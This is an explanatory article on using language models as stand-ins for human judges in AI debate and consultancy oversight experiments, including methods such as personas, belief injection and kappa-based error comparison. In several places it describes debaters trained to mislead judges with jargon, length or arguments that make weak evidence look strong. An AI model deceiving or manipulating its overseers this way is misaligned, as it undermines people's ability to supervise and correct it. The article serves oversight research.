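# Language models as stand-ins for human participants in oversight experiments

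## What oversight experiments test, and why models replace people in them

An oversight experiment tests whether a judge, helped by some procedure, can tell correct AI output from incorrect output. Researchers run these experiments because developers train AI systems partly on human ratings, which are unreliable when people can't check the output. The judge is meant to be a person, but researchers often use a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, because people are slow and expensive to recruit. They then treat the results as findings about human supervision. This inference is justified only to the extent that the model makes the same mistakes as people and is swayed by the same arguments.

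### A judge who has not read the story

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) based the experiment in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* on science-fiction stories several thousand words long from QuALITY, a collection of reading-comprehension questions. For each question, they kept the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. Two copies of a language model read the story, and one argued for the correct answer while the other argued for the wrong one. The debate lasted three rounds, with arguments of at most 150 words. Both copies could quote the story, and a program marked quotations as verified if they matched the story's text. The judge, who had never seen the story, read the debate and chose an answer.

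In this procedure, called debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. To test whether the arguing helps, experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong, and the judge decides. The judge can question the consultant, but there is no opposing system to point out what the consultant leaves out.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, not as a way to take advice. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the common method of training a model on people's ratings. People score or rank the model's outputs, developers train a second model (the reward model) to predict those ratings, and they then train the first model to earn high predicted ratings. When raters cannot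 tell true from false, this method rewards output that only sounds true. In consultancy, the consultant must argue for the wrong answer half the time, which makes this danger explicit and lets researchers measure it.

The judge is a non-expert because the AI systems can read the story and the judge cannot. This experimental handicap is called an information gap. The experimenter knows the right answer and can score the judge's answer against it, while the judge has to rely on what the debaters choose to reveal. The handicap worked in the debates that Michael and colleagues collected on the same kind of story. Judges began with an estimate between 45% and 55% in 91% of cases, so they had almost no idea which answer was right.

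The main measure is judge accuracy, the share of questions on which the judge picks the correct answer. For consultancy, Khan and colleagues average over the two possible assignments:

$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{accuracy with a truthful consultant} + \text{accuracy with a false one})$$

A judge who agreed with every consultant would score 100% on one half and 0% on the other, for 50% overall, the same as random guessing. The human judges in this experiment reached 78% with consultancy and 88% with debate.

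The larger problem is scalable oversight, which means finding ways to use AI systems' abilities to help people give accurate training signals to systems more capable than they are. A hidden story is a crude model of that situation. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) point out in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that the gap between people and very advanced AI would probably extend to mathematics, logic, creativity and factual knowledge, and six of their nine tasks have no hidden text. Hidden stories remain popular because they let researchers give a competent adult a question the adult cannot answer alone, without having to find an AI system more capable than the adult.

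### The premise is about people

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a zero-sum game in which two AI systems train by arguing against each other and a human judge decides which one gave the most true and useful information. The method assumes that, as Michael and colleagues put it, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Experiments can test this by checking whether people pick the true answer more often with debate than without it, even when a persuasive opponent argues against that answer.

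Training rewards a debater for winning by any means that works on the judge, so success against unskilled liars is only weak evidence that a judge can resist a trained debater. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested this with people in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, using debates about detective stories in which one side used devices such as needless jargon or sheer length. In pooled results for four such devices, verdicts moved about nine percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

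Irving and colleagues also make a theoretical case for debate, using an analogy with complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem needs. A judge with limited time who checks answers directly can settle problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to verify. The same judge, watching two perfect debaters, can settle any problem in PSPACE, which contains NP and, most theorists believe, much more. The analogy assumes that the judge handles the last small step correctly. Irving and colleagues leave it to experiments to test whether people do.

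A year later, Irving and Askell (2019) made clearer how much debate depends on the judge. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, they describe debate as an amplifier. A biased judge who is willing to adjust when someone exposes the bias could end up reasoning better than before, while a judge who readily accepts whatever fits the bias could end up reasoning worse. They suspect that debate works only above some threshold of ability, but they admit that this is only intuition and that nobody knows which side of the threshold people fall on.

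If these claims are roughly right, using a model as the judge requires care. We can't infer whether people are above the threshold from the fact that a model is. Debaters also adapt to their judge, so they will use different tricks on a model whose weaknesses differ from people's.

### From people playing machines to machines playing people

The first debate experiment used an image classifier as the judge instead of a person. Irving and colleagues had two programs argue over which handwritten digit an image showed, while the classifier could see only a few of the pixels. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

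Irving and Askell wanted to move beyond toy experiments of this sort. Debate in ordinary language was well beyond the AI of 2019, so they proposed using people in every role, two as debaters and one as judge, until AI was capable enough. Researchers in human-computer interaction had long used a similar method, the "Wizard of Oz" technique, in which a hidden person plays the part of a machine, but here the substitution would be open. The experiments were meant to study people, and there was no thought of replacing them.

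They also set out what a good test needs. The experimenter must know the true answer, and the false answer must be plausible. The debaters must know more than the judge, but the judge must be able to check some facts. The time allowed must be too short for a complete proof, and nothing incidental, such as tone of voice or a long pause before a lie, should give the liar away. The story experiments follow this list closely. The verified quotations are the checkable facts, and a story of several thousand words will not fit into a debate of nine hundred words.

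In one of their own informal trials, two people who knew theoretical computer science debated a question about complexity classes in front of a layperson. The layperson misunderstood the question and sided with the liar. The honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding, so never corrected it, though that would have been easy. A simulated version of this trial would go wrong in the same way only if the model judge misread the question as the layperson did.

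Michael and colleagues carried out the plan on a proper scale. Nineteen people, twelve of them undergraduates from New York University's debate team, argued and judged between February and August 2023. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and the debates were about two-thirds as long as the consultancies. The researchers also tried replacing the debaters with GPT-4 while keeping human judges, and the advantage of debate disappeared. They suspected that GPT-4 was not yet good enough at arguing or deceiving, or that they had not prompted it well enough.

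Within a year, models were serving as judges too. Khan and colleagues used both human and model judges, and in some of their human consultancies GPT-4-Turbo questioned the consultant while a person gave only the verdict. Kenton and colleagues used no human participants. They describe their model judges as "stand-ins for human judges" and say they chose them for lower cost and faster iteration. Their study made about five million calls to language models, across nine tasks with 128 questions each. They left studies with human judges to future work.

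Besides being convenient, model judges let an experimenter choose how strong the judge is, which is harder to do with people. Kenton and colleagues compared four judges, from the small Gemma 7B up to Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was also the debater in their main experiments. In this setup, a weak judge represents a person only by analogy, with the gap between the weak and strong models standing in for the gap between a person and a superhuman model. The analogy may hold for general ability but fail for which false arguments the judge accepts, and the result of an oversight experiment depends on the latter.

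### What people cost

The human experiments by Khan and colleagues took annotators more than a thousand hours. The researchers recruited thirty judges and kept twenty-one after a training phase and a test phase. They selected judges on agreement with the other judges and on the quality of written explanations, to avoid tuning the panel to the right answers. The judges gave 6,476 verdicts, which works out to at least nine minutes each if the hours cover all of them.

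The human experiments were short of questions as well as hours. People remember a story after judging a debate about it, so the researchers could use each story only once, which left 200 questions for all the human experiments. Every change of prompt or word limit they tried on people used up some of these. The model judges kept no memory of earlier debates, so the researchers could reuse the same several hundred questions as often as they liked.

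Experiments cost even more when they need a particular kind of participant. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied claims about COVID-19 and wanted equal numbers of judges with mainstream and sceptical views. They screened 650 people to find 68. Those 68 judged 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions of about eleven minutes each, or roughly 160 hours in total. Even with this much data, debate's smaller advantage among the sceptics could have been due to chance.

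Money by itself is a fairly small obstacle to using human participants, at least for short tasks. Liu and colleagues paid each person $4.50 for a session of about fifteen minutes, plus fifty cents for a correct verdict. Four hundred people completed it, for a total of $1,800 in base pay, and 369 remained after checks for inattention and implausibly fast reading. But each person gave only one verdict on one debate, and the total pay rises in proportion to the number of verdicts.

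In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) analyzed 507 decisions by people and more than 75,000 by models, about 150 times as many. At the rate Liu and colleagues paid, 75,000 human decisions would have cost around $340,000. Carro and colleagues had enough participants for five human experiments, averaging about a hundred people each, but ran more than forty with models. In a study like this, the human results, which are the ones that bear on human oversight, tend to be fewer and noisier than the model results.

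Researchers who use human participants can also find out late that an experiment does not work, as happened in a project at New York University. The researchers wanted a wider gap than a hidden story provides, so they asked people who could not program which of two outputs a piece of code would produce. These people had a search engine and either two debating models or a single consultant. The researchers ran two pilots, each with five workers, ten debates and ten consultancies, and then dropped the project in that form.

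The problem was the models, not the judges. On easy questions the models (GPT-4 Turbo, later Claude 3 Opus) could not argue competently for the wrong answer, and on harder ones they made mistakes on both sides. Claude 3 Opus also refused to help when its instructions hinted at misleading anyone. Judges did so well with a lone consultant that there was clearly no persuasive liar in the set-up for debate to protect them from.

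A model judge might have exposed the problem for a few dollars, but the judge's only qualification in this experiment was not knowing how to program. It is not easy to find a language model that can follow an argument as an educated adult does but can't read code.

Some researchers collect model judgments before human ones. Liu and colleagues showed their manipulated debates to six models, as simulated participants, before showing them to people. They kept a debate if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away, and regenerated it otherwise. This saves human time, but it also means that their human result covers only debates that had already swayed a model. People would never have seen a manipulation that works on them but sways none of the six models.

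### Stand-in or supervisor

An experiment may use a model as judge because a model will also do the judging in practice. In training from AI feedback, for example, one model rates the outputs that another learns from, and no person rates each output. An experiment with that same model as judge tests the judge that will actually be used. The model doesn't need to resemble a human judge, but the experimenter has to find out whether its verdicts are right and whether a debater can fool it.

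Carro and colleagues treat their weaker models as supervisors in their own right. Debate helped their human judges but mostly failed to help the models. They took this as a warning about fully automated training, not as evidence that debate fails for people.

A stand-in is a language model that takes the place of a human participant so that the result can be read as a result about people. This requires evidence that the model judges as people do, including being wrong where they are wrong, so higher accuracy doesn't make it a better stand-in. Rahman and colleagues gave models the backgrounds and beliefs of their human judges, and with debate these models reached 78.5% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for the people. They consider such a model a promising supervisor for advanced AI, and it may be one, but 78.5% is more than eight points too high as a forecast of how accurately people would judge.

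How to improve the judge also depends on which of the two purposes it serves. Kenton and colleagues suspect that current models are better at answering questions than at weighing a debate, and they suggest training them to judge debates. This is sound advice if the judge represents a future supervisor, but if it stands in for people, the training could make it less like them unless it teaches the judge to reproduce human verdicts, including mistaken ones, instead of correct verdicts.

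Published work does not always distinguish the two. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had four models debate moral and other contested questions before a single judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found the debaters more persuasive to Haiku when defending positions they had favored beforehand, and suggested that telling human judges about this could improve the training signals those judges give. This suggestion assumes that people would have found the same arguments convincing, which the study did not test because none of its debates had a human judge.

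The reward model in ordinary training from human feedback falls between the two uses. It is a supervisor because it assigns the rewards, but those rewards are justified only as predictions of what human raters would have said. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael expects that debate will also need an AI model of the human overseer if it is to work at scale. He also reports that models are so far not very good at judging debates, and that the method will probably need a great deal of human feedback. A judge of this kind must both hold up against the system it is training and agree with the people it represents.

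## Choosing and building a stand-in

Researchers build stand-ins in many ways, from a one-line prompt to further training on millions of human choices. Each method copies one or two human properties, such as not knowing a fact or holding a prior opinion, and leaves the rest of the model mostly unchanged. An experimenter therefore has to work out which property the result depends on before choosing a method.

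### A weaker model

The cheapest method is to prompt a small or old model to judge a debate between stronger ones. This judge resembles a future supervisor only in being less capable than the models it oversees. The design comes from "sandwiching", in which non-experts use a model to try to match experts, and the model's ability lies between that of the two groups. Kenton and colleagues kept this structure but replaced the experts with known answers and the non-experts with weaker models.

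The best-known experiment of this type is about training and involves no debate. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know what happens when people train a system more capable than themselves. They had no such system, so they used a weak model in the human role. They fine-tuned it (trained it further) on correct answers, had it label new examples, and then fine-tuned a strong model on those labels, mistakes included. Their measure was the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovered:

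$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{strong model trained on weak labels} - \text{weak model}}{\text{strong model trained on correct labels} - \text{weak model}}$$

A value of 0 means that the strong model did no better than its supervisor, and a value of 1 means that it did as well as it would have with correct labels. GPT-4, trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model, came close to GPT-3.5's performance on language tasks. This required an extra training term that encouraged GPT-4 to keep its own confident answers when they conflicted with the labels.

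Burns and colleagues also listed two ways the analogy with human supervision fails. First, human errors may be easier to imitate than a weak model's errors. A model trained on human writing has learned in detail what people say and where they go wrong, so a strong model fine-tuned on people's labels could learn to predict the labeler instead of the truth. GPT-4 was much less likely to have learned the habits of a GPT-2-sized model. Second, the training text already contained examples of people doing the test tasks well, which may have made GPT-4's ability easier to bring out than a superhuman ability would be. Both differences suggest that the experiment's results were too optimistic.

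The point about imitation probably applies to debate too. A debater trained on human writing has learned much more about what persuades people than about what persuades Gemma 7B, so it may find a person's weaknesses more easily than a small model's.

The more serious problem is that small models and people have different weaknesses. A small model stores more facts than any person but loses track of an argument, whereas an adult who knows nothing about the subject can usually still notice when a debater dodges a question.

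In a study by Carro and colleagues, small language models started with more knowledge than the human participants but were poor at weighing arguments. The questions concerned little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Before any debate, three open models with four to eight billion parameters picked the correct statement 68% to 74% of the time. The groups of people who judged alone did so 41% to 51% of the time, partly because the researchers had balanced the groups between people with true and false beliefs about the topic. After reading a debate, Gemma-3-4B was right 67.7% of the time when the argument for the truth came first and 27.3% when it came second.

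People and models are also hard to place on a single scale of strength. Kenton and colleagues found that debate could help a judge weaker than the debaters, as long as the judge was not too weak. Carro and colleagues presume that people were the furthest below their debater, with the small open models next. People gained from debate and the small models did not, though people should have gained the least if only the size of the gap mattered. Carro and colleagues accept that people and models differ in more than capability.

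### A capable model without the source text

The experimenter can instead use a capable model as the judge and withhold the text that the debaters can read. This simulates a person who lacks particular facts, without requiring a judge that reasons badly. It suits experiments on whether a procedure conveys hidden information to someone who can follow an argument.

Hiding the text works only if the judge cannot answer without it. Kenton and colleagues checked this by asking each judge the question with neither the text nor a debate. A judge that has to guess between two possible answers should score about 50%. Kenton and colleagues note that the stories in QuALITY are necessary for answering its questions, but that the short passages in BoolQ may not be necessary for answering its yes-or-no questions. A judge may also have seen a published text during training, which would also show up as a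 high score on this check.

A weak judge can lack skill as well as information. Kenton and colleagues used two versions of GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. In one version, the debaters had a text that explained the answer and the judge did not. In the other, nobody had a text, so a weak judge lacked scientific skill rather than a document. A procedure might help a judge who lacks the document, because a debater can quote the decisive sentence, but do nothing for a judge who can't follow the science.

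Hiding the story from a capable model does not make it read the debate any less closely. A person, by contrast, may skim the second round, forget a quotation from the first, or misread the question, as the layperson did in Irving and Askell's informal trial.

### Persona prompting

Persona prompting means telling a model to answer as a person with given attributes, such as age, politics and beliefs. It is meant to reproduce differences between people and takes only a few lines of text. The model fills in the person's other traits from whatever its training text associates with those attributes.

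The personas can come from real participants, as in the study by Rahman and colleagues, or from a list. Carro and colleagues drew one attribute at random from each of five categories (disability, religion, race, gender and political affiliation). Such a description doesn't include the person's views on supersonic aircraft, one of the debate topics. Unsurprisingly, adding these personas to a stated belief barely changed how often the small models answered in line with that belief (76.3% without the persona, 77.9% with it).

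A persona can also have effects the experimenter didn't intend. *Bias Runs Deep* (Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023), from which Carro and colleagues took their list, found that assigning a persona can affect how well a model reasons. If a judge with a persona does worse than one without, the cause may be a different viewpoint or worse reasoning, and the experimenter can't tell which from the verdicts alone.

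A persona mostly leaves out how the person changes their mind, an objection Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) make in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*. Telling a model that it is a courtroom judge sets a role and a tone, but gives no rule for how much a piece of testimony should change that judge's opinion.

### Injected beliefs

Belief injection makes a model judge start from a chosen opinion. Carro and colleagues needed it because the models already had the right answers. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4 was right about 85% of the time before the debate, which left few false beliefs for it to correct. With people, the researchers only had to ask participants what they believed and balance the groups.

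The simple method uses the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. Carro and colleagues told each judge that it had a prior belief about the topic and should respond from that perspective throughout. Half the judges received a true belief and half a false one, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed.

The other method alters the model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute while it processes text. Carro and colleagues first had each model answer 50 science questions under three descriptions of a persona. They averaged the activations over these 150 answers and subtracted the average for the model's ordinary answers. The result, scaled to length one, is a direction $\mathbf{v}$ that represents the persona. While the model was judging, they adjusted the activations $\mathbf{h}$ in eight consecutive layers:

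$$\mathbf{h} \leftarrow \mathbf{h} - \mathbf{v}\,\min(\langle \mathbf{h}, \mathbf{v}\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

The term $\langle \mathbf{h}, \mathbf{v}\rangle$ measures how far the activations point in the persona's direction. If it is below the threshold $\tau$, the formula adds just enough of $\mathbf{v}$ to raise it to $\tau$; otherwise, the activations stay the same. This keeps the model from drifting far from the persona, whatever the debaters write.

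To check whether a belief had taken hold, Carro and colleagues asked judges about a specific point before the debate. A judge who believes supersonic airliners never existed should also believe that American policy in the 1970s was about exploratory research, and reject the statement that it restricted an existing market. Alignment is the share of judges whose specific answer fits their general belief, and guessing would give 50%. Mean alignment on the three small open models was 58.0% with altered activations alone, 76.3% with the system prompt alone, and 79.0% with the strongest combination, which added a persona and altered activations to the system prompt.

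The differences among the methods that included the system prompt were small and could be due to chance, so the plain instruction accounted for nearly all of the effect. Altering activations alone mostly failed to produce false beliefs. Only 34.3% of Llama's answers and 36.9% of Qwen's matched the false belief, so both models usually still gave the right answer. In Gemma, pushing the activations towards well-informed personas lowered accuracy from 72.3% to 61.5%, which looks more like damage to the model than a change in its beliefs.

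One likely reason is that the direction represents a type of person rather than a claim about the world. The researchers chose ten personas they expected to be well informed, such as a physicist, and ten they expected to be wrong, such as someone afraid of flying. But someone afraid of flying can still know that Concorde existed.

Experimenters should also aim for the human rate of alignment between general and specific beliefs, rather than the highest rate they can get. The human judges' general and specific beliefs matched 67.3% of the time, compared with 87.0% for models given their beliefs by system prompt. People with a false general belief often still get the details right. Adjusting the prompt until alignment approaches 100% therefore produces a stand-in whose beliefs are more consistent than most people's.

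Carro and colleagues also report a conflict in their instructions to the judge. In the system prompt, they told it to respond from its assigned belief throughout all interactions. In the prompt for the final verdict, they told it to ignore its general knowledge but allowed it to revise the belief if the debate gave sufficiently strong reasons. Whether the judge changes its verdict or keeps it, it may be following one of these instructions without weighing the arguments.

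Under these instructions, among judges with a false belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro moved towards the truth after the debates and GPT-5.2 moved further away. The models may differ in how they weigh arguments or in how they resolve the conflict. An easy check would be to run the same debates without the permission to revise, and again with a stronger invitation to revise. If the verdicts change with the wording, they are weak evidence about debate. There is also no agreed account of what it means for a language model to believe something, so even a clear result would need careful interpretation.

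### A pool of labelers with added errors

A single prompted model gives much the same answer every time, while answers from a group of people vary. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) wanted simulated labelers that would disagree with each other and with themselves, as crowdworkers do. Their labelers chose the better of two responses to an instruction.

AlpacaFarm made thirteen simulated labelers by using several models and varying the prompt format, the examples in the prompt and the number of comparisons per request, to imitate disagreement between people. It then reversed 25% of the choices at random to imitate how one person's choices vary from one occasion to the next.

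Variability was measured as how often one rating differed from the majority of three others. For people the figure was 0.35. A single GPT-4 prompt gave 0.10, which was far too consistent, even though it agreed with human raters about as often as they agreed with each other. The pool of thirteen gave 0.26, which was still too consistent, and adding the random reversals raised this to 0.43, which was too erratic. A reversal rate below 25% might have matched people better.

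Random reversals lower agreement with people by a predictable amount. If a labeler agrees with the human majority at rate $p$ and the experimenter reverses a share $\varepsilon$ of its choices, the new rate is

$$p' = p(1-\varepsilon) + (1-p)\varepsilon$$

The pool agreed with the human majority 65% of the time, so reversing a quarter of its choices should lower agreement to about 57.5%. Dubois and colleagues call this noise unbiased because it doesn't change which response is preferred on average. They added it because training on simulated ratings without it did not go wrong the way training on human ratings does.

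Unbiased noise, which reverses some of the stand-in's judgments at random, is a limited model of human error. People make more mistakes on long or technical material, and they often make the same ones. A debater can learn to exploit these shared mistakes but can't make a random reversal more likely by changing the argument. Adding noise helps when an experiment depends on how unreliable the labels are, but it shows little about how well a judge would resist a debater trying to mislead.

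### Models trained on human responses

Fine-tuning on human data bases a stand-in's behavior on records of what people did rather than on guesses about how they behave. The best-known example is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) presented in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They wrote out 160 psychology experiments as text, including more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people, and trained Llama 3.1 70B to predict each participant's next choice. The training counted only errors in predicting choices, not errors in predicting the task descriptions.

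Centaur predicted the choices of participants whose data had been held back from training better than the original Llama did and, in almost every experiment, better than the specialized models psychologists had designed for those tasks. Because it was trained to predict human responses rather than right answers, it can learn people's lapses and biases as well as their skill.

In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) finetuned models on data from 210 studies, with 2.9 million responses from about 400,000 people. On studies the model had not seen, their best model's predicted distribution of answers was 26% closer to the human distribution than it was before finetuning. The improvement was 71% when the model had trained on some of a study's conditions and had to predict the others, so the method works much better close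 to its training data.

That matters here because neither collection consists of human judgments of debates between AI systems. Choosing between two gambles or answering a survey question is very different from reading nine hundred words of argument about a story. Using Centaur as a debate judge would assume that what it has learned also applies to debates, and that assumption needs to be tested against human verdicts. Fine-tuning directly on debate verdicts would be better, but few exist, and collecting more takes the human time that a stand-in is supposed to save.

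### Models of how beliefs change

The most elaborate stand-ins pair a language model with an explicit account of how people change their minds. The account can be an equation. Cheng and colleagues used several, including one from the economist David Grether. For a court deciding whether a defendant is guilty after hearing evidence $s$, it can be written in terms of odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{guilty}\mid s)}{P(\text{innocent}\mid s)} = \left(\frac{P(s\mid\text{guilty})}{P(s\mid\text{innocent})}\right)^{\beta}\left(\frac{P(\text{guilty})}{P(\text{innocent})}\right)^{\alpha}$$

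When $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both equal 1, this is Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities. Suppose a juror thinks guilt is 20% likely and hears testimony that is four times as likely if the defendant is guilty. A juror who follows Bayes' rule moves to 50%. One who underreacts to evidence, with $\beta = 0.5$, reaches only 33%, and one who gives too little weight to the starting probability, with $\alpha = 0.5$, reaches 67%.

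Cheng and colleagues put rules for updating beliefs into prompts and had models decide criminal cases from the records of the Old Bailey, London's historic criminal court. Large models broadly followed the rules, but small models did not follow them consistently from prompts alone. When the strongest evidence for conviction came first, GPT-5 convicted in 87.0% of cases after one round under Bayes' rule, and in 26.1% under a rule that holds beliefs close to a fixed point. For Llama-3.1-8B, the same change of rule lowered convictions only from 46.9% to 41.0%, although the change had a larger effect when the weakest evidence came first.

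Cheng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models, rewarding them for stating a probability close to the one the equation gave. This reduced Llama-3.1-8B's average error from 0.237 to 0.175 on settings of the equations outside the training range. They also estimated $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from the verdicts in 446 court sessions and put those values into prompts. With these prompts, the stronger models matched the real verdicts more often than with persona prompts, by roughly 5% to 9%.

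An equation of this kind sets how far the judge's belief moves for a given strength of evidence, but the language model still decides how strong the evidence is when it reads the testimony. A skilled but dishonest debater works by making weak evidence look strong, so the equation leaves out a step that oversight depends on.

In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) used a Bayesian network of related beliefs instead of a single equation. A Bayesian network is a diagram of claims whose probabilities depend on one another. For example, someone who thinks that short videos reduce attention span is more likely to agree that social media are making people stupid. A language model splits each message from the persuader into separate claims and identifies the beliefs each claim is relevant to. A fixed calculation then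 updates the probabilities, and the language model writes a reply that fits them.

The improvement seems to come from the calculation. Moore and colleagues also tested a version that described the network in the model's prompt but left out the calculation. Another model rated this version's conversations as much less human-looking than the full version's, and no more so than those from a plain prompt.

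This stand-in also relies on assumptions. Moore and colleagues made each simulated person responsive to only one of logic, emotion or authority, and they set these types by hand. In the 32 human conversations they analyzed, the only clear pattern was that appeals to authority were associated with less persuasion. They also left out trust between the speakers and threats to a person's identity. Each proposition needs its own network, and their 27 networks mostly covered matters of opinion. An oversight experiment would need networks for questions with known answers.

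### Matching the method to the experiment

The methods can be combined, as Carro and colleagues did with personas and beliefs, but each addition brings its own weaknesses.

| Property the experiment depends on | Stand-ins that attempt to reproduce it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Capable model without the source text; weaker model | Hiding a text leaves reading and reasoning intact; a small model may know the facts but fail to follow the argument |
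| Prior belief | Belief injection; persona prompting; belief network with a chosen starting point | Injected beliefs are more consistent than people's, and movement may be instruction-following |
| Inattention | Random errors; fine-tuning on human responses | Random errors do not rise with length or difficulty; existing training data do not cover long debates |
| Variability | Pool of varied labelers with random errors; varied personas; fine-tuning on human responses | Random errors are not shared between judges, so a debater cannot exploit them |
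| Persuadability | Belief-updating equation; belief network; fine-tuning on human responses | A language model still decides how strong each argument is, or the training data come from other tasks |

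## Checking whether the stand-in makes human mistakes

A stand-in should be wrong on the same questions as people, because an oversight experiment is mostly about the wrong verdicts. If a dishonest debater fools people on some questions and the model on others, an experiment with the model will point to the wrong weaknesses. Comparing the model's overall accuracy with people's on questions they have already judged won't reveal this problem, since the model can be right as often as they are but wrong on different questions.

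### Equal accuracy, different errors

Suppose a person and a model each answer 100 two-choice questions and get 70 right. They might miss the same 30, in which case they give the same answer to every question. Or the person might miss 30 and the model a different 30, with both right on the remaining 40. Comparing their accuracy can't distinguish these cases.

Raw agreement, the share of questions on which the two judges give the same answer, is 100% in one case and 40% in the other. It is hard to interpret by itself because two accurate judges will often agree even if they have nothing else in common. If the model's errors were unrelated to the person's, both would be right on about 49 of the 100 questions (0.7 × 0.7) and both wrong on about 9 (0.3 × 0.3), so they would agree on about 58 by chance.

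Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, corrected for this when they compared people with image-recognition programs. They adapted Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between raters. For judges with accuracies $p$ and $q$, the agreement expected by chance is

$$c_{\text{exp}} = pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

and kappa is the observed agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most there could be:

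$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

A kappa of 0 means the judges agree exactly as often as their accuracies predict, and 1 means they always agree. A negative kappa means they tend to fail on different questions. In the example, kappa is 1 if the errors coincide and −0.43 if they never do.

When several people have judged each question, the experimenter can compare the model with all of them at once. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of vision models, gives an equivalent formula for this:

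$$\kappa = \frac{2\,\mathrm{Cov}(m, h)}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $m$ is 1 if the model is right on a question and 0 if it is wrong, and $h$ is the share of people who are right on it. The covariance is positive if the model tends to fail where many people fail. Accuracy is the average of $m$ and doesn't depend on $h$, so a new model can be more accurate than the old one but have a lower kappa with people.

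The person and the model must judge the same material, and neither can be nearly perfect or close to guessing. A judge who is right 95% of the time makes only ten errors in 200 questions, too few to show a pattern. Geirhos and colleagues also stress that similar errors are necessary but not sufficient to conclude that two judges work in the same way. For example, a person and a model might both reject a true answer, the person out of boredom and the model because the answer came second.

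There is no agreed threshold for a good kappa. Researchers have used the measure most in vision, where *LAION-C* (2025) compared models with people on a test built from distorted images. It found values between 0.15 and 0.45 and took them as a sign that models and people still behave quite differently.

### How often a model repeats a person's error

The study of COVID-19 claims by Rahman and colleagues provides enough numbers to work out kappa for a debate experiment. Their human judges were right after 70.1% of debates, and GPT-4o without a persona was right after 69.8%. Going by accuracy, GPT-4o looks like a nearly perfect stand-in. If its errors were independent of people's, the expected agreement would be

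$$0.701 \times 0.698 + 0.299 \times 0.302 = 0.580$$

The reported agreement was 67.9%, so

$$\kappa = \frac{0.679 - 0.580}{1 - 0.580} = 0.24$$

Because every claim was either true or false, these figures imply that the person and the model were both wrong in about 14% of debates. People were wrong in 29.9% of debates, so the model repeated a little under half of their errors.

The persona judges, modeled on the human participants, were more accurate, but their judgments were no closer to people's. Only the accuracies and the reported agreement in this table are published figures, and the other values are calculated from them.

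| | GPT-4o without a persona | GPT-4o with personas |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with debate | 69.8% | 78.5% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 58.0% | 61.5% |
| Reported agreement with people | 67.9% | 66.1% |
| Kappa | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Share of human errors the model repeated | 47% | 29% |
| Share it would repeat by chance | 30% | 22% |

An experimenter who used the persona judges to find cases where debate misled people would have missed about seven in ten of them.

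The published agreement table does not name the default model or the persona set-up, so matching accuracies to agreement rates is partly a guess, though the guess makes little difference to kappa. If the default judge was the small model Qwen2.5-7B (70.7% accuracy), kappa is 0.23. If the persona judges were those whose personas the debaters could not see (77.3% accuracy), kappa is 0.13.

Sampling error is a bigger problem. If the comparison covers all 448 debate sessions, the 95% interval for kappa is roughly 0.13 to 0.34 without personas and 0.01 to 0.23 with them. The uncertainty is probably larger than that, because only 51 people gave the 448 verdicts. So there is only weak evidence that the personas made GPT-4o less like people, and no sign that they made it more like people.

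Rahman and colleagues tested agreement rates against 50%, the rate expected if both judges guess. A model can exceed that rate simply because it and people are both often right. The persona judges' 66.1% agreement is far above 50%, but only about two standard errors above the 61.5% expected if their errors were independent of people's.

The model and the person also seem to have judged different debates. Judges in this study could question the debaters, and the researchers ran each claim again with the model as judge, so the debaters answered the model's questions instead of the person's. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from the debates rather than the judges. Giving the model the person's transcript would fix this, but the model could then no longer question the debaters.

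Personas did help with consultancy, where they raised agreement from 52.2%, about chance, to 64.7%. An experimenter who had validated the personas on consultancy alone might have assumed that they would also help with debate.

### How often people agree with each other

The fair standard for a stand-in is the human agreement ceiling, which is how often two people agree with each other on the same questions. Two people might also have a kappa as low as 0.24, so without knowing the ceiling, we can't attribute a low kappa to the model alone.

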